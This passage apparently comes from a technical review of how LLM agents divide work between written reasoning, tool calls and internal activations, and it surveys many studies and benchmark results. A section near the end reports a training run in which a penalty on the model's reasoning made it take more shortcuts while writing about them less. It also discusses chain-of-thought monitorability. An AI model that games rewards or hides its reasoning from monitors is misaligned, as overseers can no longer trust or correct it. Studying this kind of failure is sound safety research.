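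The formula fits GPT-4o's scores well, but the researchers chose its two numbers to fit those scores, so the match is not a successful prediction. They attribute the rising error rate to the model spreading its attention more thinly over earlier tokens as the text grows. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with a correlation of about −0.7. But both also change with the length of the chain, so the correlation doesn't show that the wider spread causes the lower accuracy.

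Attempts to improve the written reasoning achieved little. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy on the deep puzzles by about one point, and telling them the exact number of swaps raised it by four to seven. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 perfect solutions raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on the easiest puzzles but only 0.9 on those deeper than 20 swaps. The researchers take this as evidence of a limit in the architecture that training can't remove, but one small model and one set of examples are weak support for such a broad claim. They did not try reinforcement learning on the puzzles.

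The solver's advantage is real, but the prompt named the solver and wrote out the call, with the start and target already filled in. The model had to copy the call and then report and explain the answer, without having to recognise that a solver would help, choose one or write one. The paper describes this advantage as an upper limit on what delegation can add, because the solver never makes a mistake.

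Even under these conditions, 6% to 24% of runs failed because of errors in formatting, parsing or copying between the model and the tool. Smaller models failed more often. These errors probably also caused GPT-4o's slow decline with the solver, since a solution with 50 swaps gives the model more to copy than one with 10.

The horizon is the depth at which written tracking becomes unreliable for the models in the study. The solver did better at every depth, not only beyond the horizon. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the OpenAI reasoning models ran at medium effort. Current models may well have longer horizons.

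### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

An earlier debate about puzzles was about whether a model that fails to write out a long solution has failed to reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding one piece at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

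Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, summarise Apple's findings before disputing what they mean. On easy puzzles, models without a thinking mode did as well as or better than models with one. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the thinking models approached that point, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Apple's researchers saw this as a basic limit on what extra reasoning can achieve.

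Khan and colleagues at Pfizer attribute the models' failures to the test. A tower of $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so 13 disks take 8,191. At about 8 tokens a move, the answer alone needs 65,528 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. They also calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish without a mistake only 44% of the time. They cite Lawsen, who points out in a reply that some of the puzzles had no solution.

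The token limit is a good objection for the tallest towers, but it can't explain why models wrote less while they still had room, or why they failed on River Crossing, where solutions can be short. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips with a boat that holds three, but when the Pfizer researchers gave o4-mini this puzzle without tools, it could not produce a valid sequence of moves. In some runs it wrote that solvable puzzles like this one were "logically impossible".

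The calculation about small errors is correct, but it supports Apple's observation as much as it undermines it, because it predicts the same failure on long procedures.

The researchers then gave o4-mini and GPT-4o a Python interpreter. Both models solved River Crossing with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched through every possible position. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o predicted that a full search would take too long. It wrote and ran a program based on a plausible shortcut, then submitted a solution that broke the puzzle's rules. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but it failed in a simulation the model had written to test it. The model then switched to a method that moves couples together, tested that and gave a correct answer.

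The reply concludes that the models could reason all along and lacked only the means to act. This conflates the claim that the system solved the puzzle with the claim that the model reasoned its way to the solution. Identifying where each part of a solution came from helps separate the two.

| Run | Source of the method | Source of the moves | Check before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap puzzles in writing | Model | Model | Model, if any |
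| Swap puzzles with the solver | Experimenters | Solver | Model, as the prompt asked |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, Python | Model | Interpreter | Built into the search |
| River Crossing, 20 pairs, GPT-4o | Model (wrong) | Interpreter | Did not catch the error |
| River Crossing, 20 pairs, o4-mini | Model (wrong, then right) | Interpreter | Simulation written by the model |

The interpreter carried out the many steps without mistakes, which Apple had found models were weak at. The models still had to turn the rules into a program. With five pairs, this took a standard textbook search method, so success is evidence that a model understands the rules and can program, but not that it could work through the puzzle itself.

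The 20-pair runs are more interesting because both models had the same tool but only o4-mini solved the puzzle. OpenAI trained o4-mini, but not GPT-4o, to reason at length, so the result fits the idea that written reasoning matters most once brute force is no longer an option. But there is only one documented run per model, with no success rates, and the models differ in many other ways.

### Editing code instead of writing thoughts

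All of these models could write any amount of text around their tool calls. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), of the chip company Qualcomm, removed that possibility in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to repair faulty Python functions using only a text editor.

The editor shows the program with numbered lines, followed by any error from its tests. The model replies with one command, which can add, replace or delete a line, replace a word, or end the session. The editor makes the change, runs the tests again and shows the new state. The model has up to ten turns and writes no thoughts.

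For the `average` function from the repair example, the model's first command might be `REPL 4 >>>        total += float(p)`, which replaces the fourth line with one that converts each price to a number. The tests would then fail on "n/a" instead of the first price, and the model could respond to that failure. Each command requires only a small decision, and the editor stores the current program.

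Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers damaged correct programs with one to five random changes each and recorded the commands that would undo the damage. This produced 35,223 demonstrations without a human or stronger model writing them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 9,760 harder repairs, where the faulty programs were a language model's wrong answers. The model being trained earned a reward for the edit that made the tests pass and lost points for badly formed commands or for failing to stop once the tests passed.

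The researchers compared the resulting models with the same Llama models trained on written solutions to reasoning problems, and with the original models, which were given three examples and answered immediately. The table shows the share of 1,317 test repairs that each model got right in a single attempt.

| Model | Editor, no written thoughts | Trained to write reasoning | Answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
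| Llama 1B | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3B | 13.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama 8B | 21.7% | 23.3% | 33.4% |

The two smaller models clearly did better with the editor. Their written reasoning often broke down into repeated sentences, strings of line numbers or made-up test results. Removing the chain of thought does no harm when a model can't write a coherent one, and a short command leaves much less room for error.

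The comparison is uneven, though. The editor models practised on code repair, went through reinforcement learning and saw new test results after every edit. The models that wrote reasoning learned only by imitation, from general reasoning problems, and had to answer within 2,048 tokens without running anything. The study therefore shows that a small model can improve its repairs without written reasoning, but not that leaving out the reasoning caused the improvement. The practice or the test results might have produced the same gain in a model that also wrote a chain of thought.

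At 8 billion parameters the order reversed, and the editor model did worse than the same model answering at once. The researchers suggest that working one edit at a time made it harder for the model to draw on its earlier training. With four attempts, written reasoning scored highest, at 46.2%, compared with 32.7% for the editor model.

One of the 8B model's written solutions includes reasoning that the editor format leaves out. The task asked for the sum of a number's factors, and the program did this correctly but failed its tests. The model worked backwards from the expected results to find that the tests counted only *prime* factors, then wrote a correct program. A model limited to editing commands could still make that inference in its activations, but would have nowhere to write the intermediate steps.

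### Kimi K2 with and without a thinking stage

Much larger models have also done well as agents without a thinking mode. *Kimi K2* reports results on SWE-bench Verified both when the model writes a single patch without running any tests and when it works in a loop with a command line and a file editor. None of the models compared used a thinking mode.

| Model | Single patch | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
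| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% |

The Claude scores for the agent loop in *Kimi K2* come from Anthropic, so they may reflect a different harness. An agent loop evidently does little for a model that has not learned to use one. The loop added 14 points for Kimi K2, whose developers had trained it heavily on tool use, but DeepSeek-V3 gained only 2 points and Qwen3-235B lost 5.

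A score of 65.8% without a thinking stage is impressive, but the model may still have reasoned in writing, because a model with no thinking mode can write a paragraph before each tool call.

The developers later released Kimi K2 Thinking, which alternates long reasoning with tool calls. It scored 71.3% on the same test, 5.5 points more than the original, but a September 2025 update without thinking had already reached 69.2%. The model card for Kimi K2 Thinking compares it with that update on many other tests.

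| Test | K2, September version | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.2% | 71.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 7.4% | 60.2% |
| AIME 2025 without tools | 51.0% | 94.5% |
| AIME 2025 with Python | 75.2% | 99.1% |
| HMMT 2025 without tools | 38.8% | 89.4% |
| HMMT 2025 with Python | 70.4% | 95.1% |

The mathematics scores give the most direct evidence on whether tools can replace reasoning, because they cover all four combinations of thinking and tools. On AIME, Python alone raised the model's score from 51.0% to 75.2%, a little over half of the gain from thinking alone. On HMMT, the share was about 60%. An interpreter can therefore make up for much of the missing reasoning, even in competition mathematics, but a thinking model without Python still scored about 19 points higher on both tests than a non-thinking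 model with it.

Thinking seems to have added only two or three points on software repair and command-line work, whereas the gap on web search was 53 points. An agent can learn a great deal from a test suite about what to do next, which may leave less for long reasoning to contribute. Web search has no such signal, so the agent has to decide for itself which lead to follow and whether a page answers the question.

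However, these are two different models, not one model with reasoning turned on and off. The developers trained K2 Thinking to stay on task through 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, and say that earlier models degraded after 30 to 50. Because BrowseComp requires very long searches, this training could account for much of the difference. The original K2 also ran with different settings, including a shorter context window in some tests, so even the 5.5-point gain on SWE-bench has several possible causes.

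A better test turns thinking on and off in a single model. Li, Yue and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their benchmark measured tool choice, so it provides little evidence about long agent tasks. The experiments that deleted MiniMax M2's earlier reasoning are better evidence for those tasks. M2's score fell far more on BrowseComp than on SWE-bench, which matches the pattern in the two Kimi models, although M2 still wrote new reasoning at every turn.

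### When the tool made no difference

An agent can call a tool and get the right answer when it would have got it without the tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two agents that answer questions about images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Both write Python code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image, then continue from the result.

In one case, the agent was asked what a glove in a photograph of street food was made of. It wrote and ran a program before answering, but the program only loaded the original image and displayed it again.

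The study compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model that had never seen a tool call. The separate model's training data came from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool steps rewritten as text. The tests covered photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives, and for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. These percentages somewhat favor the alternatives, which had two chances to match each success. Comparing each agent directly with itself avoids this. The table covers only the problems on which the agent called a tool.

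| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. DeepEyesV2 also wrote slightly more with tools, averaging 445 tokens compared with 413 without them. The effect on accuracy varied by task. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score from 33.1% to 41.5% on TreeBench, a test of reasoning about photographs, but lowered it from 43.1% to 37.8% on the mathematics test WeMath.

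This seems to contradict Lin and Xu, whose model solved many hard mathematics problems only when it had Python. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. The image is already in the model's context, so cropping or enlarging it is mostly computation, and the model could usually do without these operations on these tests. Lin and Xu's problems often required searches far too long to write out. The two image agents were also small and trained in a particular way, and the researchers do not extend their findings to tools in general.

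They then tested which part of the loop the agents relied on. They edited finished runs, either blanking out the code's result or removing the code and keeping the result, and had the model answer again from the edited history. On photographs, DeepEyesV2 with the results blanked out was right or wrong on the same problems as the full agent 90.0% of the time. With the code removed, this fell to 82.8%, about the same as when it used no tools.

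For DeepEyesV2, then, writing the code usually mattered more than the result it returned. The agent may have learned a format and answered less well when part of it was missing. Or the code may have served as written reasoning, because a program that names the region to inspect or the quantity to calculate records a plan that the model can read back. By contrast, Thyme's answers on photographs agreed with the full agent's more than 99% of the time whether the researchers removed the code or the result, so neither contributed much that the other could not.

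## Where decisions are made: written reasoning, tool arguments and activations

Writing code helped DeepEyesV2 even when researchers blanked out the code's output. A tool call can evidently contain reasoning, since its arguments are text that the model writes and can later read. Turning off a model's thinking mode removes only the section set aside for reasoning, so the model can still reason in the other text it writes, including tool arguments.

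### Reasoning with thinking turned off

Ronacher explains how software turns off a model's thinking. A thinking model normally opens its reply with a marker that starts the thinking section. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, instead begins the reply with the marker that closes the section, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking. He suspects some other services block the opening marker. Neither method changes the weights, so the model keeps whatever it has learned about working through a problem in steps.

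Those steps can also appear in tool calls. Ronacher reports that some older models, with thinking turned off, wrote their reasoning into shell commands. They used `echo` to print the text and sent the output to `/dev/null`, which discards it. Such a command does nothing, but its text stays in the context, where the model can use it for the next step. He doesn't say how often this happened.

A model can also reason inside a useful call. In round 3 of the repair example, a model without a thinking section could send this edit:

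```python
def average(prices):
    # Prices arrive as text. The test expects 4.00 = (4.50 + 3.50) / 2,
    # so skip "n/a" and divide by the number of prices kept.
    kept = [float(p) for p in prices if p != "n/a"]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

Python ignores the comment, but the model writes it before the lines that depend on it. The comment contains the same arithmetic as the written reasoning in the original run. Even without the comment, the name `kept` records a decision that the last line uses.

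| Where the model works something out | Does turning off thinking remove it? | Can later steps read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking section | Yes | Yes, unless the harness deletes it |
| Message before a call | No | Yes |
| Comments, names and strings inside a call | No | Yes |
| Activations | No | Only in part |

A score "without reasoning" is therefore usually a score without a thinking section, as with Kimi K2 on software repair. Comparing it with the score with thinking on shows developers how much the thinking mode helps, but probably underestimates how much written reasoning contributes, because the model can do some of the same work elsewhere, such as in its tool calls. The underestimate is likely to be largest for coding agents, whose calls can run to hundreds of lines, and small for agents whose calls contain only a booking number.

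The Qualcomm experiment with the text editor came closer to removing written reasoning. Its models could still have reasoned in comments in the program, but their demonstrations included no examples of this.

### A tool that does nothing

In 2025, Anthropic gave its models a "think" tool for reasoning between tool calls. It takes one argument, a piece of text called `thought`. According to the description given to the model, which Willison reproduces in *The "think" tool*, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database". The harness only adds the thought to the log.

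Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks with tools and long written policies. On the airline tasks, the model succeeded 37.0% of the time with neither the tool nor extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the model's thinking mode. With the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests, it succeeded 57.0% of the time. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%.

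Anthropic did not test the prompt with examples without the tool, so the 20-point airline gain can't be credited to the tool alone. Without those examples, the tool did about as well as extended thinking. On SWE-bench, Anthropic compared 30 runs that had a version of the tool with 144 that didn't and found a small but statistically significant average improvement of 1.6%.

The tool was useful partly because it let the model reason about results that arrived after its response had begun. At that time, extended thinking took place only before the response. Interleaved reasoning now lets models think about later results without the tool. Anthropic now recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases, and Docker's *Think Tool*, a documentation page for agent developers, describes the tool as unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning.

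### Tools that call the same model

Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, went further and divided reasoning among four tools. Each tool is a new call to the same model, with a prompt for one job:

- break the question down without answering it
- recall two or three similar problems and their solutions
- check the reasoning so far for mistakes
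- find the step that went wrong and suggest another route

The model decides which tools to call and when. Each call receives only the text passed to it, not the full context of the main run, and the harness returns its output as an observation.

| Model | AIME 2024, plain | AIME 2024, with tools | MATH500, plain | MATH500, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 14.6% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
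| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% | 32.1% | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 8.8% | 43.2% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 29.8% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.7% | 43.3% | – | – |

MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, mostly easier than those in the AIME. On the AIME, GPT-4.1 with the tools scored nearly as high as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored 44.6%.

The comparison is biased towards the tools, because the plain models received only the instruction to solve the problem, while the others received a long prompt that told them to reason before answering and could also generate code as an extra tool. On a separate set of 50 problems, giving Llama 3.3 70B any one of the four tools raised its score from 52.8% to between 74.9% and 79.5%. The tools do very different jobs, so such similar gains suggest that much of the improvement came from the prompt, the code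 or the additional writing.

A fairer comparison used a single prompt that listed eight reasoning steps in a fixed order. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.0% with that prompt and 80.0% with the tools, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0% and 80.0%. Separating the steps into tool calls may help, although the eight-step prompt did not mention code.

A call counts as tool use only if something outside the model contributes to the result. A call to the think tool is written reasoning in the format of a tool call, because the log contains only what the model wrote. The call returns no new information and nothing that could contradict the model's reasoning.

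The cognitive tools are harder to classify. Their output comes from the same weights, so if the model misremembers a fact in the main run, the tool may well repeat the error. But each tool works from a shorter context and a human-written prompt, and can give an answer the model would not have written without it. The tools are best seen as written reasoning that the harness has split across several contexts. A study that counted tool calls would record a run with five calls to these tools as heavy tool use, even if the agent never consulted an outside source.

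### Running the layers again

Some models do more of their reasoning without writing it anywhere. A looped language model sends its activations through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. If $F$ is that group of layers and $h^{(t)}$ is the set of activations after $t$ passes, then

$$h^{(t)} = F\left(h^{(t-1)}\right)$$

This gives the model more steps of computation per token without adding weights or text.

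In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested whether the extra passes help a model plan its calls. For their closest comparison, they took two ordinary models with about a billion parameters and looped versions that other researchers had converted from them. They trained all four on the same examples of tool calls and ran the looped versions with eight passes. The table shows accuracy on single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

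| Model | One call, one tool offered | One call, several tools offered | Several calls to one tool | Several calls, several tools offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.2% | 50.0% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B, looped | 55.0% | 58.0% | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8% | 28.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, looped | 43.5% | 40.5% | 31.0% | 6.0% |

Popescu and colleagues conclude that looping mainly helps when a task needs several calls. The scores in the third column support this, but those in the last column hardly change, and Llama improved almost as much on the simplest tasks as on tasks that needed several calls to one tool.

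They also tested Ouro, a family of models that its developers trained to loop from the start. Ouro has no non-looping version, so they compared it with ordinary models trained on the same examples. Those models were a poor baseline. After that training, Qwen3-4B scored 2.5% on tasks with several calls to one tool, whereas its standard release scored 87.5%. Ouro had a stronger result on NESTful, a test in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones. Ouro-2.6B solved 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 34.5% for the standard release of Qwen3-8B, which has three times as many parameters.

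The same model was generally more accurate when it made more passes per token. In one task, Ouro-1.4B had to turn a list of numbers into text and then tidy the text. With one pass, it wrote a call to a function that didn't exist and left out the second call. With two passes, it wrote both calls but got the first function wrong, and with three it got everything right. Some of this effect comes from training, since a model that has learned to use several passes will do badly when it has to stop after one.

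All three of the study's tests are static, so the models never had to recover from a failed call. The results show that more of the planning of tool calls can happen in activations, but they don't show that an agent could respond to unexpected results without written reasoning.

### Switching between activations and text

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, built agents that alternate between unwritten and written steps. An ordinary model uses its final activations to choose a token and then reads that token as its next input, which discards everything in those activations except the choice. In the hybrid agent's latent mode, a small adapter turns the final activations $h_t$ directly into the next input $e_{t+1}$:

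$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple curved function. The agent enters latent mode by writing a special marker. It returns to text when the adapter's output is closer to the closing marker than to any other token.

The agent still needs text for its final answer and for its tool calls, because the software that runs the tools can't read activations. In their training examples, Zou and colleagues also kept some important steps in text so that people could check them. Other designs use text for different parts of the reasoning. *HybridCoT* keeps mathematical operations in text and compresses the explanation around them, while *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* describes an agent that reasons in latent form on routine turns and writes a chain of thought on hard ones.

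Text also matters in reinforcement learning, which works by changing the probability of what a model chose. The agent calculates its latent steps instead of sampling them, so they have no probability to change. The probability of a whole run depends only on $\mathcal{T}$, the positions where the model wrote a token:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \pi(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

Training can make a particular tool call more or less likely, but it changes the latent steps only indirectly, through the weights that produce both.

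The table compares the 8-billion-parameter agent with the strongest text-only agent of the same size in the study.

| Test | Text only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| WebWalker (finding information on websites) | 32.0% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| MATH500 | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The gains on mathematics are within the study's margin of error, which averages 3.8 points on those tests. The gains on agent tasks are clearer, but latent reasoning may not explain all of them. The hybrid agent's training included a bonus for using both Python and search in the same run. Without the bonus, its GAIA score fell to 38.8%, the same as the text-only agent's, although it kept most of its lead on WebWalker. The hybrid agents also ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text-only ones.

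To find out whether the agents really used their latent steps, the researchers altered those steps and measured accuracy on MATH500.

| Change to the latent steps | 8B agent | 14B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Each step replaced by the nearest token | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Latent mode blocked, so all reasoning is text | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Steps shuffled within each block | 73.2% | 76.4% |
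| Random noise added, twice the size of the step | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Steps taken from a different problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |

Steps from another problem hurt performance much more than heavy noise did, so the agents were using the content of the steps and not just the extra computation. More surprisingly, replacing each latent step with the nearest token, an ordinary word or word fragment, lowered scores by only one or two points. This suggests that nearly everything the agents used on these problems could have been written down. The training helps explain this, because the adapter learned to imitate the tokens of written solutions.

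It is also good evidence for the researchers' view that people can inspect latent steps by reading off the nearest tokens. If those tokens had missed much of what the steps contained, the replacement would have hurt performance more. The same method may not work for computation inside the layers, which doesn't have to correspond to words.

### Does the written thought cause the call?

The experiments on latent steps measured final answers in mathematics, so they don't show whether changing a thought changes an agent's next action. A model's activations could determine a tool call before the model writes any reasoning. The reasoning would then match the call and look convincing, even though the agent would have made the same call without it.

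Editing a thought and watching the next call would help separate these possibilities. Suppose an experimenter pauses the repair in round 3, just before the edit, and changes "skip n/a" in the model's reasoning to "count n/a as zero". Let $h$ be the rest of the context, $r$ the original reasoning, $r'$ the altered version, and $a$ an edit that counts the entry as zero. The effect of the change is

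$$P(a \mid h, r') - P(a \mid h, r)$$

A large difference would mean that the thought influences the edit, but it would not prove that the original reasoning was complete, since the edit could also depend on factors that the model never wrote down. A small difference would be harder to interpret. The test that expects 4.00 is still in the context, and counting the entry as zero gives 2.67, so a capable model might detect the conflict and ignore the altered thought even if it had relied on the original one.

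Deleting a model's earlier reasoning from the context is a cruder version of this test. Baichuan-M2 failed almost completely without that text, which shows that its later calls depended on it, although the unfamiliar format of the edited history could explain part of the drop.

Agents also act against what they have written, as in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, so a written judgement can be correct and relevant without determining the next tool call.

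Another approach looks for the decision before the reasoning begins. The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* were fairly good at predicting whether the next step needed a tool, and the direction that Gong and colleagues found can switch Qwen3-8B's calls on and off. But Gong and colleagues ran their main analysis with thinking mode off, so it can't show whether written reasoning would have changed the decision. Even a very accurate early prediction might only mean that the right call was obvious. For example, almost any agent would start the repair by running the test. Runs in which an agent reasons its way from one plan to another would be more informative, because a prediction made at the start should fail on them if the reasoning matters.

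The distinction between text and activations is also not entirely sharp, because every token the model writes changes the activations that produce the next one. Written reasoning can therefore affect a tool call only through activations. It is still unclear how much of the decision is already fixed when the model starts writing.

### A penalty that hid the reasoning

Training can cause what a model writes to differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example in a passage quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

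The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less in its writing, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the total rose by the same 26% as the features in its solutions, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who judged the model only by what it wrote about shortcuts would have thought its behaviour was improving.

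In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model wrote about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which points to the penalty as the cause. This is one small run, and none of Google's production models came from it. Still, it shows that the model did not need to write about a shortcut to take one, which answers part of the question about cause.

Models seem to be much worse at changing their reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on problems with an added rule about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The problems included tool calls and software repair. The leading models followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often kept breaking it after writing that they had broken it. Larger models did somewhat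 better. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made control worse, and telling models that someone was monitoring them improved it only slightly.

OpenAI regards this as reassuring, because a model that can't keep to lowercase letters will probably also struggle to disguise a plan. But leaving out a reason may be easier than following an arbitrary style rule. Google's model also didn't have to hide anything on purpose, since training made some kinds of text less likely. The OpenAI researchers accept that direct training pressure on reasoning could make it less informative even if models have little control over it. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of any current model.

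### What a reader learns from each record

A complete log of calls and results shows what an agent did, whether or not the agent mentions it, because an action has to pass through the harness to have any effect. If the repair agent made `average` return 4.00 for every list, the edit would reveal the cheating even if the agent described it in its reasoning as a careful fix. Google's researchers could likewise count unmentioned shortcuts only because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions.

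Tool calls reveal much less about an agent's reasons. Suppose two agents send the same edit, which skips "n/a". One skips the entry because it has concluded that a missing price should not count towards an average, and the other because skipping it makes the test pass. Given another data file and no test, the first would probably skip missing prices again, while the second's behaviour would be hard to predict. Written reasoning could reveal this difference in advance, provided the second agent wrote down its actual reason.

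Written reasoning can also reveal what the agent didn't act on, such as a fix it rejected or a warning it decided to ignore. The tool calls alone would look the same if the agent had never noticed the warning.

Zou and colleagues tested how much a reader loses when part of the reasoning is unwritten. They hid the latent steps and asked other models to judge from the remaining text, tool calls and results whether each answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The 8B hybrid agent wrote 302 tokens of text per problem, compared with 596 for its text-only counterpart. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked a correct run above an incorrect one 84% of the time for the hybrid agent and 77% for the text-only agent. The stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 96% and 94%, but it could solve many of the problems itself and so depended less on the record.

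The remaining text was therefore enough to judge whether an answer was right, which is easier than judging why an agent acted. An agent can reach a correct answer by a shortcut, and a judge that approved that answer would still succeed on this test.

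## Dividing effort between thinking and acting

Written reasoning and tool calls draw on the same limited supply of tokens, time and money. Suppose a budget of $B$ tokens has to cover $n$ rounds, each with $r$ tokens of reasoning and $c$ tokens for the call and its result:

$$B = n(r + c)$$

With 12,000 tokens and $c = 500$, an agent that reasons for 2,500 tokens a round gets 4 rounds, and one that reasons for 500 tokens gets 12. Reasoning longer in each round gives the agent more chance to notice what its context already implies, but leaves it with fewer tool results to work from.

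### Check or commit

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) reduce the final reward with each check the agent makes. An agent that solves the task after $t$ checks earns $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. In the simplest version, one of several boxes holds a prize, and the agent can either look inside a box or choose one as its final answer.

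Looking for a bug is similar. Suppose the repair agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the prices arrive as text, a 20% chance that the list is empty and a 20% chance that the test expects a rounded result. If it fixes the likeliest cause at once, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it checks that cause first and finds it, it earns $\gamma$. Otherwise two equally likely causes remain, and the agent can either check again or guess. Checking first is therefore worth

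$$0.6\,\gamma + 0.4\,\gamma\cdot\max(\gamma,\ 0.5)$$

| Share of the reward kept after each check ($\gamma$) | Fix at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The rule in *Calibrate-Then-Act* is to commit when confidence in one option exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the likeliest option. This is exact for two options, because one check shows which is correct. With three, the rule can recommend a check when committing would be better. In the middle row, it recommends a check because the agent's confidence of 0.60 is below 0.65, but fixing at once is still slightly better.

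When Ding and colleagues supplied the probabilities, even Qwen3-8B could work out the best policy. Estimating the probabilities was harder. On questions about obscure facts, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A simple correction fitted to earlier answers cut the gap to 3 points. Agents given corrected estimates in their prompts balanced cost and accuracy better than agents trained only by reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

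### Longer thoughts or more steps

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared the two uses of a token budget on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of working websites. Their agent, built on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, needed some written reasoning. It completed 23.8% of tasks when it wrote a thought before each action and 14.8% when it wrote only actions. Starting from the version with thoughts, they tried three ways of spending more tokens:

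- telling the agent to think again before each action, up to four times
- sampling three to seven candidate actions at each step and taking the most common one
- telling the agent to reconsider when it announced that it had finished, so that it could carry on acting

Reconsidering at the end raised the success rate to at least 28%. The other two methods gained less than 3 points with a similar number of tokens. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information that extra steps can provide.

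That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only 62 tasks, so a five-point gain is about three tasks. The most successful prompt also asked for more thought just when the agent would otherwise have stopped, so the result may mainly show that the agent tended to stop too early. Asking the agent to reconsider too many times confused it and lowered its score.

Next, the researchers trained agents to use more steps, while limiting the length of each practice run. They tested the agents on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which mostly uses live websites.

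| Limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

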